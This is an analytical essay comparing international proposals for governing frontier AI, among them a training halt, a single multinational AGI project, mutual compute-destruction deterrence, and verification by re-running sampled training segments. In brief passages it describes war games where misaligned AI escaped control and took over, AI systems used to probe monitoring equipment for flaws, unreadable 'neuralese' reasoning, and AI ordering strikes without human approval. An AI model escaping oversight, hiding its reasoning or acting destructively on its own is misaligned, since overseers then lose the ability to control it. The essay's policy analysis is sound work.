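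Small clusters are the hardest to find. The drafters expect intelligence services to locate data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those below 100 could be quite difficult to find. Yet 1,000 H100s can reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in a month. One secret run of that size would probably not be a disaster, since many existing models have used more compute. The risk would grow if researchers outside the coalition kept improving their methods, because small clusters could then produce more dangerous models. MIRI accepts that such progress could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips. It expects this to take a state with little compute many years, but gives no supporting calculation.

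The last line of defence is force, and MIRI's own examples count against relying on it. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran to show how the world can respond to states that pursue forbidden technology. But sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and they also note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI gives that treaty's record as the minimum level of adherence to aim for, but matching it would not be enough. The treaty can be useful even though four states have escaped it, whereas the halt would fail if one state built an uncontrolled superintelligence. Threats of attack would also be least credible against an outsider with nuclear weapons, and neither MIRI's reply nor the agreement explains what the coalition would do about such a state.

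The coalition could probably hold back a state with few chips and no nuclear deterrent for some years. Its success would depend much more on its largest members, including China. *Local detours on a narrow path* examines a similar treaty proposed by the campaign group ControlAI and argues that the treaty would probably struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work.

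### "If implemented today"

The drafters believe that their plan would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI [artificial superintelligence] if implemented today". They add that advances in AI could make it less effective. The conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, July 2026) repeats both statements unchanged, eight months after they were first made.

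The delay matters because the agreement restricts training new models much more than using existing ones. This made sense to the drafters in August 2025, when they thought it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. They say that if a model could do a substantial part of AI research itself, governments would also need to control how people ran it. Such controls would be more invasive, and it is unclear how well they would work. The American restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 concerned finished models, which a ceiling on new training would not have affected.

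Changes in how developers train models could also weaken the plan. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers covers a paper on how much distributed training, which spreads a run over many sites, threatens the control of compute. The agreement would ban research into such methods, but those already published would remain known.

The other missing condition is political will, which the drafters say does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, says that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change this quickly. In the meantime, it suggests that the United States and China start with smaller steps. They would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits while testing verification methods together. This path is more realistic than an immediate halt, but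 it takes time, during which companies would keep training more capable models and installing more chips that inspectors would later have to find.

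## What if one multinational project did all frontier training?

MIRI's agreement would stop frontier training everywhere. Other proposals would let it continue inside one project owned by several governments, which would ban it everywhere else. This is the strongest form of custody, because the body that holds the chips also decides what to train on them. Inspectors would still have to look for secret runs, but they would not have to judge which company's frontier run was safe enough to continue.

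### One laboratory for the world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a high-security facility that would be the only place allowed to train AI above a set amount of compute. They argue that audits of finished models come too late, because a model may acquire dangerous abilities during training. They think someone has to monitor the whole run and be able to abort it, and that this requires one tightly controlled site.

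MAGIC's researchers would first try to build systems about as capable as GPT-4 whose workings and limits people understand. They would move on to more capable models only once they had proved these systems safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Member states would share the benefits, starting with tools for single scientific tasks, such as predicting protein structures.

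Governments would enforce the ban elsewhere by ordering cloud companies to refuse any training run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues say this needs no new monitoring within each country, since cloud companies already track how much computing power their customers use. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest clouds and also train their own models, so they would be policing themselves. Later, members would add a directory of advanced chips and controls on exports to non-members, giving governments a more independent check. Members would also lower the limit as algorithms improved.

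The proposal lists several drawbacks to its plan. One site might make slower progress on safety than many separate research groups, so a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories could replace it. Some of the safety research would also be dangerous if it leaked. For example, a method that makes a smaller model equally capable could also make the largest existing models far more capable. Scientists would therefore work on computers cut off from the internet, undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and risk prison if they disclosed secrets.

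This secrecy conflicts with the promise that every country may join. Hausenloy and colleagues would resolve the conflict by including many countries in the ban but few in the most advanced research, so most members would give up frontier training without seeing much of the project's work. The proposal does not explain how members would vote or who could stop the project if it broke its own rules.

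### Intelsat for AGI

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a membership list, a voting rule and a draft treaty for such a project. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill calls his plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. He presents it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The draft treaty is explicitly an interim arrangement, with a deadline for replacing it.

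The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and it would own the resulting models. MacAskill uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

It would have nine founding members:

- the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes"
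- the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips

Other countries could join later by buying equity. MacAskill wants China to do so, but assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, although the leading chipmaker, TSMC, is based there. Taiwan could join later under the name Chinese Taipei, perhaps with discounted equity in return for its factories.

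Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved. This limit is a thousand times MIRI's. A million H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take 29 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and the largest data centre of late 2026 could power only about a million of them. Most companies could therefore carry on as before, although the project could change the limit.

A company could train a model above the limit if it let the project verify that the model was not learning to automate AI research. MacAskill is concerned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that improve AI drive very rapid progress. A companion note, summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), argues for restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI research, while promoting helpful ones such as forecasting. The note says this may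 not be technically feasible. Restricting capabilities selectively would be difficult with general-purpose models, because a model that programs well is useful for both ordinary software and AI research.

Countries that stayed out could remain "in good standing" if they verifiably stopped frontier training and did not attack members, including by cyberattack. In return they would get:

- cheap but restricted access to the project's models
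- the right to trade in AI-related products
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty
- a share of the project's equity and profits

Half of the equity set aside for these countries would be split equally among them and half according to population. If 180 countries qualified, the equal half would give each about 0.03% of the project, or roughly $280 million a year on annual profits of $1 trillion. Countries that lost their good standing would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade. Only full members could buy frontier chips, so even a compliant outsider would have trouble building a rival project later.

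### Could anyone outvote the United States?

The United States would hold 52% of the project's equity, and the eight other founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing would receive 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote.

In MacAskill's design, most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. These include which company to hire, what values and limits to train into the AI, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights.

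At first sight, the two-thirds rule forces the United States to find partners. With the support of every other founder it would have 67% of the equity, just enough. But the result changes if companies buy much of the equity, because their shares carry no votes. MacAskill does not work through this case, and the calculations here are not his. If companies bought the whole 23%, the American share of the votes would be:

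52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) = 52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

The United States would then pass the two-thirds bar alone. It would also have the same share at the start, before the project had sold any of the 23%, and some of the most important decisions, such as which company to hire, would come early.

The American share could be even higher. The draft treaty lists "influence over the decisions" as a benefit for members only, so the 10% might carry no votes if non-members hold it. The table shows the American share if all of the 10% carries votes and if none of it does.

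| Who buys the 23% | Does the 10% carry votes? | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% |
| Countries | No | 57.8% |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% |
| Companies | No | 77.6% |

The United States reaches two thirds of the votes once companies own 22 of the 23 percentage points if the 10% carries votes, or 12 if it doesn't.

These figures assume that equity without votes is excluded from the total. The draft treaty makes vote share proportional to equity but does not specify whether non-voting equity counts. If the total includes all equity, the United States stays at 52% and always needs nearly 15 more points from other countries.

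Under the first way of counting, the United States would hold 67.5% of the votes, and only the separate requirement for the founders' consent could restrain it. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to a major decision, so any four could block one. If the eight smaller founders had equal stakes, four of them would together own only about 7.5% of the equity.

MacAskill's design includes this consent rule, but the draft treaty omits it and requires only two thirds of the vote share. If the United States held 67.5%, it could choose the developer, release the weights and amend the treaty without any other country's agreement. A final text would need to require the founders' consent and specify which equity counts.

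Even then, the list of major decisions does not include starting or pausing a training run, or changing the 10²⁷ limit. These would be ordinary decisions, which the United States could make alone. The main exception would be if the project's "responsible scaling policy", which sets safety conditions for further development and needs a two-thirds vote, included rules on them.

### Shutdown switches and split weights

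Voting rules would restrain the United States only as long as it obeyed them. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Once the project had built AGI, the American government could seize the data centres within its reach and ignore the treaty. MacAskill proposes two physical safeguards against this.

The first is a set of data-centre shutdown switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. MacAskill does not specify whether one leader could act alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop the whole project. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, he accepts that the United States might refuse these switches. He mentions a milder arrangement from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only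 its own.

The milder arrangement depends on where each founder's chips are. Suppose every founder kept its chips at home and the United States seized the American half. The other founders could then destroy only the half they still controlled, which would leave the United States with all the project's remaining computing power. To deter a seizure, they would have to own chips in the American data centres, with switches that American engineers could not disconnect.

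The second safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard cryptographic method. With nine founders, it could work like this:

1. The project encrypts the weights with a secret key, which is a large number.
2. It chooses a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key.
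3. It gives each founder one other point on the polynomial and destroys its own copy of the key.
4. Any six founders can combine their points to reconstruct the polynomial and read off the key. Five points are consistent with every possible key, so five founders learn nothing.

The number needed, six of nine, is the same as in the consent rule, so the split could give the founders a veto over the use of a stored model even if the treaty did not. It would protect a model in use less well, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to run or train it. Whoever controlled the building then might be able to copy the weights. MacAskill recommends the method only "if technically feasible".

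### Pooling almost all compute

A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would make it easier for members to stop the project and would cover more of the world's computing power. The IOCCR would gather most frontier compute, including the compute for running finished models, into a few monitored sites. States would use its models there for approved purposes, and monitors would check everything the AI systems exchanged with the outside world. This would partly close the gap that MIRI's halt leaves around the use of existing models.

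The IOCCR would have a strong executive so that it could act quickly, like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which managed those industries for six countries from 1952. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could switch off computing power or impose a pause against the executive's wishes. As a last resort, a state could attack the data centres, which the IOCCR would place far from cities. As conditions stabilised, states would regain control of part of the compute under quotas that reflected population and need, and the IOCCR would shift mainly to monitoring.

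Compared with MacAskill's plan, this makes it much harder for one powerful country to protect a dangerous run. But 30% of the members could also halt a safe run to win concessions on something else. The threat of military attack might deter the IOCCR from abusing its position, but it could also turn a dispute over AI into a war.

### A project without the United States or China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes a joint project for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources that cannot keep up with the frontier alone. The lead drafter works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The first-named author, Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, is not the Abecassis who helped draft MIRI's agreement. The 29 contributors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

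They argue that countries without frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can cut off access or use their data against them. If they limit their use of those models, they may fall behind economically and militarily. These countries could train their own frontier models by pooling computing power, researchers and data.

Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They warn that these estimates are unreliable. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised AI chips each by 2027. If these chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of their peak, one gigafactory would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. All five would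 need about 58 days if they could share a run efficiently. This looks like enough computing power for a serious attempt, although the project would still depend on chips from American companies.

The evidence on talent is weaker. The blueprint reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The count includes people who left their home countries for American laboratories, and it does not show that they would return.

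The blueprint does not propose a ban on frontier training elsewhere, so its project would add a competitor to the race rather than replace American and Chinese developers. It could still help bring about a single project. MacAskill thinks that other democracies would bargain better with the United States if they formed a coalition first, and he lists an AGI programme of their own among the threats they could make. The blueprint's partnership could serve as both the coalition and the threat if its members were willing to merge it into a larger project later. They would probably be reluctant to do so after spending tens of billions of dollars to become independent.

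### More time, or just faster progress?

The main argument for one project is that it could slow down without a rival overtaking it. When several developers are close together, any of them that pauses may lose its lead. A project with a monopoly could pause for a few months when its models began to do AI research, and MacAskill thinks even a pause that short could be hugely valuable. He expects AI systems at that stage to greatly increase the labour available for safety research. If they are only about as capable as people, he thinks it may be possible to control or simply pay them even if their goals are not quite right.

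The project would have to pull ahead to gain this freedom. MacAskill wants its training runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would be otherwise. He accepts that this would speed up AI development, but would "gladly trade" an earlier AGI for more control over when development stops and starts.

The size of that trade depends on how fast compute is growing anyway. If frontier training compute doubles every six months, a run three times larger arrives about 10 months ahead of schedule, and one ten times larger about 20 months ahead. The project would need to pause for that long to return to the old schedule. If it paused for only three months, the world would reach each level of training compute earlier than without the project. However, the project could choose when to pause, and could wait until it had models useful for safety research. This is a reasonable trade only if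 the project actually pauses and no rival catches up in the meantime.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, gives reasons to doubt both conditions. Combining Western compute could increase the American lead over China, which would leave more time to pause. But China might centralise its own efforts in response, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off chip supplies. A pause might also be politically harder if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China. Hadshar and Davidson add that regulation could restrain a race among Western companies, and that competition sometimes improves safety, for example when companies scrutinise each other's models.

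China would struggle to match a tenfold increase because it has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, according to Epoch AI's estimates from customs data. Theft of the weights is therefore the more serious threat to the project's lead. More countries in the project would mean more people and sites to protect. The draft treaty requires the models to withstand even cyberattacks by states, a standard far above what any AI company had reached in 2024.

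To keep the project secure, MacAskill proposes keeping the founding group small, starting with countries that already share secrets, and splitting the weights. In an online discussion of a companion report, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one participant suggests that the project could also require strong security from its contractors, and that member countries would have less reason to build their own frontier models, which might leak or be released openly. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would probably be harder to steal from than several separate ones. But they note that it would attract more serious attacks and, if it grew large enough, might give attackers more ways in. They think it is unclear which effect would be larger.

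Bureaucracy is the other obvious drawback, since a slow project could lose its lead or make dangerous mistakes. Forethought proposes giving other countries influence over only a few major decisions and letting the United States run the project from day to day. This should help with speed, but it would also let the United States refuse to pause. MacAskill's case for the project depends on its ability to slow down at the right moment, so other countries should arguably have influence over decisions to pause or resume a training run. Letting any four founders order a pause of limited length would be a simple way to do this without slowing routine work.

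Researchers are divided. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. MacAskill tentatively favours an international project over the alternatives, though he says in the newsletter version that he has become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make their AI safe. Either would reduce the value of a monopoly that could pause, but the drawbacks of creating one would remain.

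## Could the United States and China police each other's data centres?

MacAskill's plan puts all frontier models under one owner, which makes it necessary to restrain that owner's largest shareholder. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a "Plan A" with no central owner. Companies would keep training their own models, and each government would regulate the companies on its own territory. The United States and China would monitor each other's data centres closely enough to notice a breach, and each could disable the other's newest data centres.

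The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit whose earlier scenario, AI 2027, forecast a race to superintelligence that ended in disaster. Plan A is also a year-by-year story, but it is presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the story assumes the American government makes only good choices, while other governments behave as they plausibly would and cheat when it benefits them. Such a story can show whether the parts of a plan fit together, but it is weak evidence that the plan would work, because the writers decide what happens.

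### From declared chips to joint rules

Under the deal, each country first publishes where its AI chips are, how many it has and how many it is making, and then admits the other's inspectors. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, told 80,000 Hours in a July 2026 podcast interview (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that he thinks large data centres hold about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress, so governments need not hunt for laptops and small servers. According to Alexander, governments could trace many of the remaining chips through the manufacturers' customer records. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips.

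China would first have to find its own chips. Kokotajlo warns that smuggled chips could ruin a deal that both governments wanted. If China had lost track of many of them, it could not prove that it wasn't hiding them.

The deal also pauses new training. The two governments order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors to the factories. Existing chips move to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other country's auditors check that the monitoring equipment works. Alexander expects this equipment to take one or two years to prepare. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that each country would still have to trust the other's first declaration, the monitoring hardware and the people who settle disputes. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, much of the core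 verification work has not started or is behind schedule.

Training resumes in the early 2030s at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable models may be and raise it together. They want most progress to come from more compute, because they can destroy chips but cannot make people forget an algorithm. A "Consortium" decides which new algorithms are too dangerous to use. It starts with the two powers and grows to include most major countries within a year or two. Kokotajlo admits that he and his co-authors "handwave" over how much power each member would have.

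In the scenario, the Consortium pauses AI development in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and puts large numbers of them to work on safety research. Even with this slowdown, the economy would change faster than at any time in history, roughly doubling every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37. The scenario ends with a handoff of some authority to AI systems around 2040.

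Chips that inspectors miss are less dangerous under Plan A than under MIRI's halt. A country that had hidden 1.5% of the world's mid-2026 stock would have the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days. Under the halt, that run would produce the most advanced new model anywhere. Under Plan A, the declared projects would keep advancing with far more compute, and Alexander reports an estimate that the hidden project would need more than a decade to become decisive. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who expects a small hidden cluster to reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's largest companies to get there in months. However, *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

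### Research in public

Plan A relies heavily on "total research transparency". Companies would publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques, along with live logs of the work in their research data centres. They would keep customers' conversations private. They would also withhold the model weights, so outsiders could use a model but not remove its safeguards.

Live logs would help close the gaps that monthly reports leave. Kokotajlo notes that a company visited by auditors once a month knows exactly how long it has until they return. Auditors might also fail to recognise a dangerous experiment that the company had labelled safety research. A rival company would have the expertise to recognise it and a commercial reason to complain, so the regulator would hear from both sides, as a court does. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought more ordinary auditing would probably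 be enough.

Governments would also settle what companies may do by arguing over what the logs show. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes transparency as the main mechanism for deciding on regulation. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that develops a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, which makes them much more capable but breaks existing safety techniques. Outsiders notice this in the logs, and it becomes international news. If the Chinese regulator sees no problem, the United States can object, then threaten tariffs or other penalties, and in the extreme case threaten to destroy the compute.

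No council votes on the matter and no international inspector can order a pause, so companies can do anything that does not alarm a major power enough to make it act. Kokotajlo says his greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something very dangerous. He thinks anyone who finds this risk unacceptable should favour shutting down AI development altogether.

Publishing everything is the opposite of MIRI's ban on publishing certain research. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario, one commenter argues that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replies that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to stricter limits if governments become willing to impose them.

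Another commenter imagines how the system might fail. An Indian company publishes a new method in too little detail for anyone to reproduce it. An American agency with 200 staff, busy with complaints about other countries' models, spends months working out what has happened. By then European and American companies have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over a small change in a safety score. The commenter doubts that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. That figure is a guess, but the scenario illustrates a weakness in relying on public logs. Regulators may not understand a logged experiment in time to act, and even if they do, they may have more urgent work.

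### Holding the rival's chips

If the deal collapsed after several years, companies would have much more compute than when it began. Kokotajlo suggests that a developer that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month from it in 2033. Plan A's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", which would destroy the data centres built under the deal and return both countries to roughly where they started.

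Kokotajlo recommends two methods, preferably used together. Under the first, new chips in the United States and China would work only while they kept receiving coded messages from the other country. Either government could disable the other's new chips by stopping its messages.

The second method is cruder but harder to hack. Each country would build its new data centres in a third country within easy reach of its rival, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, China could seize the sites in Mongolia and the United States could seize those in Canada. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips rather than let the other side have them. Seizing the sites would be less likely to start a world war than a Chinese missile attack on data centres outside Washington.

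The host countries would have to agree. Kokotajlo is not committed to Mongolia or Canada, and thinks some country would accept in return for money, access to the data centres or part ownership of them. A host could also physically destroy the chips itself, which he sees as a major concession. He expects difficult negotiations over who may destroy what.

The coded messages resemble the permission mechanism in Belfield's chip agreement, except that they come from a rival government. Under Plan A, each power would therefore have technical control over the other's new chips, without a central custodian. That control would not cover all compute. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, each country would also keep enough chips in "cold storage" to match what it had before the deal, and its rival could not destroy those.

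The idea of deterring an AI race by threatening the hardware is older than Plan A. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists the likely means as cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

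This kind of deterrence does not need an agreement. Each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, and it may have to attack targets on the rival's soil. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the risk of a wider war by making the steps of escalation clear, placing data centres in remote areas and being more open about what happens inside them. Plan A would make such precautions part of a deal in which the two governments agree beforehand which chips each could destroy, where the chips would be and how to disable them. That should make an attack less likely to escalate, but the two countries would first have to reach a very demanding agreement.

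### Dry tinder

Plan A's safeguard has to be strong because the plan makes a breakdown more dangerous. While training is restricted, computing power builds up, and this "compute overhang" could drive a sudden jump in capability if the restriction fails. In the Forethought article, Tom Davidson compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry tinder.

Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own figures. The world's compute would grow by about 0.7 powers of ten a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. The authors also estimate that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. This gives a simple formula:

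speed-up = 5ⁿ, where n is the number of tenfold increases in compute

By the start of 2033, compute would have grown about a hundredfold, so n = 2 and the explosion would be 25 times faster. By 2040, compute would have grown about a hundredfold again, so n = 4 and the explosion would be 625 times faster. The table applies these speedups to an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

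| When the deal breaks | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| Start of 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

The last row depends on how fast compute grows after 2033. At the low end of the paper's range, an intelligence explosion in 2040 would last about a day and a half, and at the high end about five hours. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the factor of five is also uncertain. But unless that factor is badly wrong, the time to respond to a breach would shrink from months to days or hours as the deal went on.

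Unused algorithms would build up along with compute, because companies would publish ones that the Consortium had forbidden them to use. A country that broke the deal could then start using all of them at once. More countries and companies would also reach the frontier, so more of them could start an explosion. Davidson thinks this could make the pause unstable, since a government that feared a secret attempt by someone else would be tempted to move first.

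How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent the explosion, Plan A could create the danger it was supposed to avert.

### Would either side carry out the threat?

For the threat to work, China and the United States would have to detect a violation, destroy the chips quickly and be willing to do so. Davidson sees problems with all three.

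A few days' delay in detecting a violation could be too long. By then the violator might have superintelligence, or have copied its model weights and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to search for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse to search for these flaws, though he notes that people strengthening the equipment would need to look for them too.

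Destruction could also take too long. A country planning to break the deal might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, then fly in troops to defend its data centres. Keeping its forces far from the host country would help. The arrangement would become harder to manage once Europe or another power caught up, because its data centres could not all be within easy reach of both the United States and China. If China were responsible for destroying Europe's data centres, for example, the two could cheat together and the United States might be unable to stop them.

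Davidson worries most about whether governments would choose to act against a violation. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows that an attack would bring retaliation. Here, the same fear of retaliation would protect a country that broke the deal. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because the United States could otherwise rebuild quickly. By then, these would make up most of both countries' physical economies.

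China would have another reason to hesitate. Davidson reports that, in the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. If both lost everything except the chips in cold storage, the United States would have 80% of what remained and China would have 8%. China would go from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. The threat would therefore be least credible against the United States, which is also the country most likely to be ahead.

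Kokotajlo agrees that the cost of destroying compute would be enormous but considers this an advantage, because governments might threaten to do it over tariffs if it were cheap. He wants them to do it only to prevent something they fear even more, and to use ordinary diplomacy for lesser disputes. On slow detection, he replies that anyone could see dangerous work in the live logs as it happened.

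Kokotajlo also accepts that a government might call the others' bluff. Suppose a new American president favours faster AI development, and companies claim to have found a safe route to superintelligence. Other countries doubt the claim but are not frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so the United States goes ahead. He considers even this better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks and criticise the companies' safety cases.

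This defence of the plan is reasonable when a country breaks the deal openly and others have time to debate the danger. It is weaker if the country tampers with the logs and the explosion takes 14 hours, since governments would have to discover the deception, agree on what it meant and give up much of their economies within a day. Kokotajlo argues that each year of the deal gives governments more reason to keep it, because they would have more to lose. But they would also have more to lose by punishing a violation, so the problem would get worse the longer the deal lasted.

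As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could take over the decision as the overhang grows, bombing the data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also hand a very consequential decision to AI systems early, and a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy.

### Restricting chips instead of algorithms

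Davidson would rather begin with the opposite policy, banning new data centres and chip factories while letting algorithms improve slowly. If that deal broke down, there would be much less overhang, because countries would need time to build the extra compute before they could use it.

The disadvantage is that better algorithms may be more dangerous than more chips. With plenty of compute, developers can run very large models that reason step by step in ordinary language, which people can check. More efficient systems might reason in "neuralese", internal numerical signals that people cannot read. Plentiful compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. According to Kokotajlo, if a safety technique makes a model ten times as expensive to run, a world still building data centres can absorb the cost within a year or two. He also expects larger versions of familiar models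 to be less risky than new kinds of AI.

Both policies are hard to reverse. Governments could not withdraw an algorithm once people knew it, and secret projects could copy it. Governments could in principle destroy data centres, but Davidson doubts they would. He points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. He concludes that governments should restrict hardware first, because they could allow more chips later if new algorithms proved too hard to make safe. He is not sure this would be safer overall, and he supports Plan A's basic aim of slowing down. Kokotajlo calls the alternative "very reasonable" and says he would be very happy with it.

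Davidson's case looks stronger while the monitoring and shutdown equipment is unproven. Plan A depends on that equipment working, and by the late 2030s it would have to work within hours, whereas a ban on new data centres would leave more time to correct mistakes. The ban would still need controls on algorithms, as MIRI's halt would.

### The authors' odds

The AI Futures Project has tried out its ideas in about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In most, players began a few months before AI research was automated and could act as they liked. Leaders often agreed to shut AI down only after a system had escaped control, by which time it was usually too late.

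About ten games started with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but some still failed. In roughly two of them, players restricted compute without research transparency and made little progress on safety. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another, the AI systems were safe, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Ten games are too few to estimate a success rate, and they skipped the hardest political step by assuming that the two leaders wanted a deal.

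80,000 Hours reports the authors' estimate that Plan A, or something like it, has a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen. He likens this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but still prefers the plan to the alternatives he has examined. He might switch to supporting a complete shutdown if that proved more politically feasible and more stable.

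## Can anyone check that the rules are kept?

All of these arrangements depend on verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps the agreement. MIRI's halt needs inspectors to find clusters of a few hundred chips, and Plan A may need governments to notice a breach within hours. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, divide the problem into four questions:

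1. Do companies accurately describe the computing they declare?
2. Does that computing have the properties that the rules require?
3. Are declared data centres also doing undeclared work?
4. Are there data centres that nobody has declared?

A regime is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations of the first three kinds but only 30% of hidden data centres, that state would build a hidden data centre and face a 30% chance of being caught.

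Baker and colleagues consider only computing that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Their methods could miss smaller violations, including some breaches of MIRI's halt. Checking that a company keeps the rules also doesn't establish that its models are safe, because badly chosen rules could still allow a dangerous one.

### Checking what companies declare

The main way to check a declared training run is to repeat parts of it. The company regularly saves copies of the unfinished model and records which data it used between one copy and the next. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, which reveals nothing about the model but would expose any later change. The inspectors then choose some of the segments between copies at random, rerun them on chips they trust, and see whether they get nearly the same result.

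Random sampling keeps this affordable. If the company has falsified a fraction f of the segments and the inspectors repeat n of them, then:

chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The earlier example was a run on 100,000 H100s for 87 days. If the company saves a copy every 12 or 13 minutes, the run divides into about 10,000 segments. If 5% of them are false, inspectors who repeat 60 segments have a 95% chance of catching at least one false one. That takes 0.6% of the original computing, or about 600 chips working alongside the 100,000. If only 1% are false, the inspectors need to repeat about 300 segments for the same chance.

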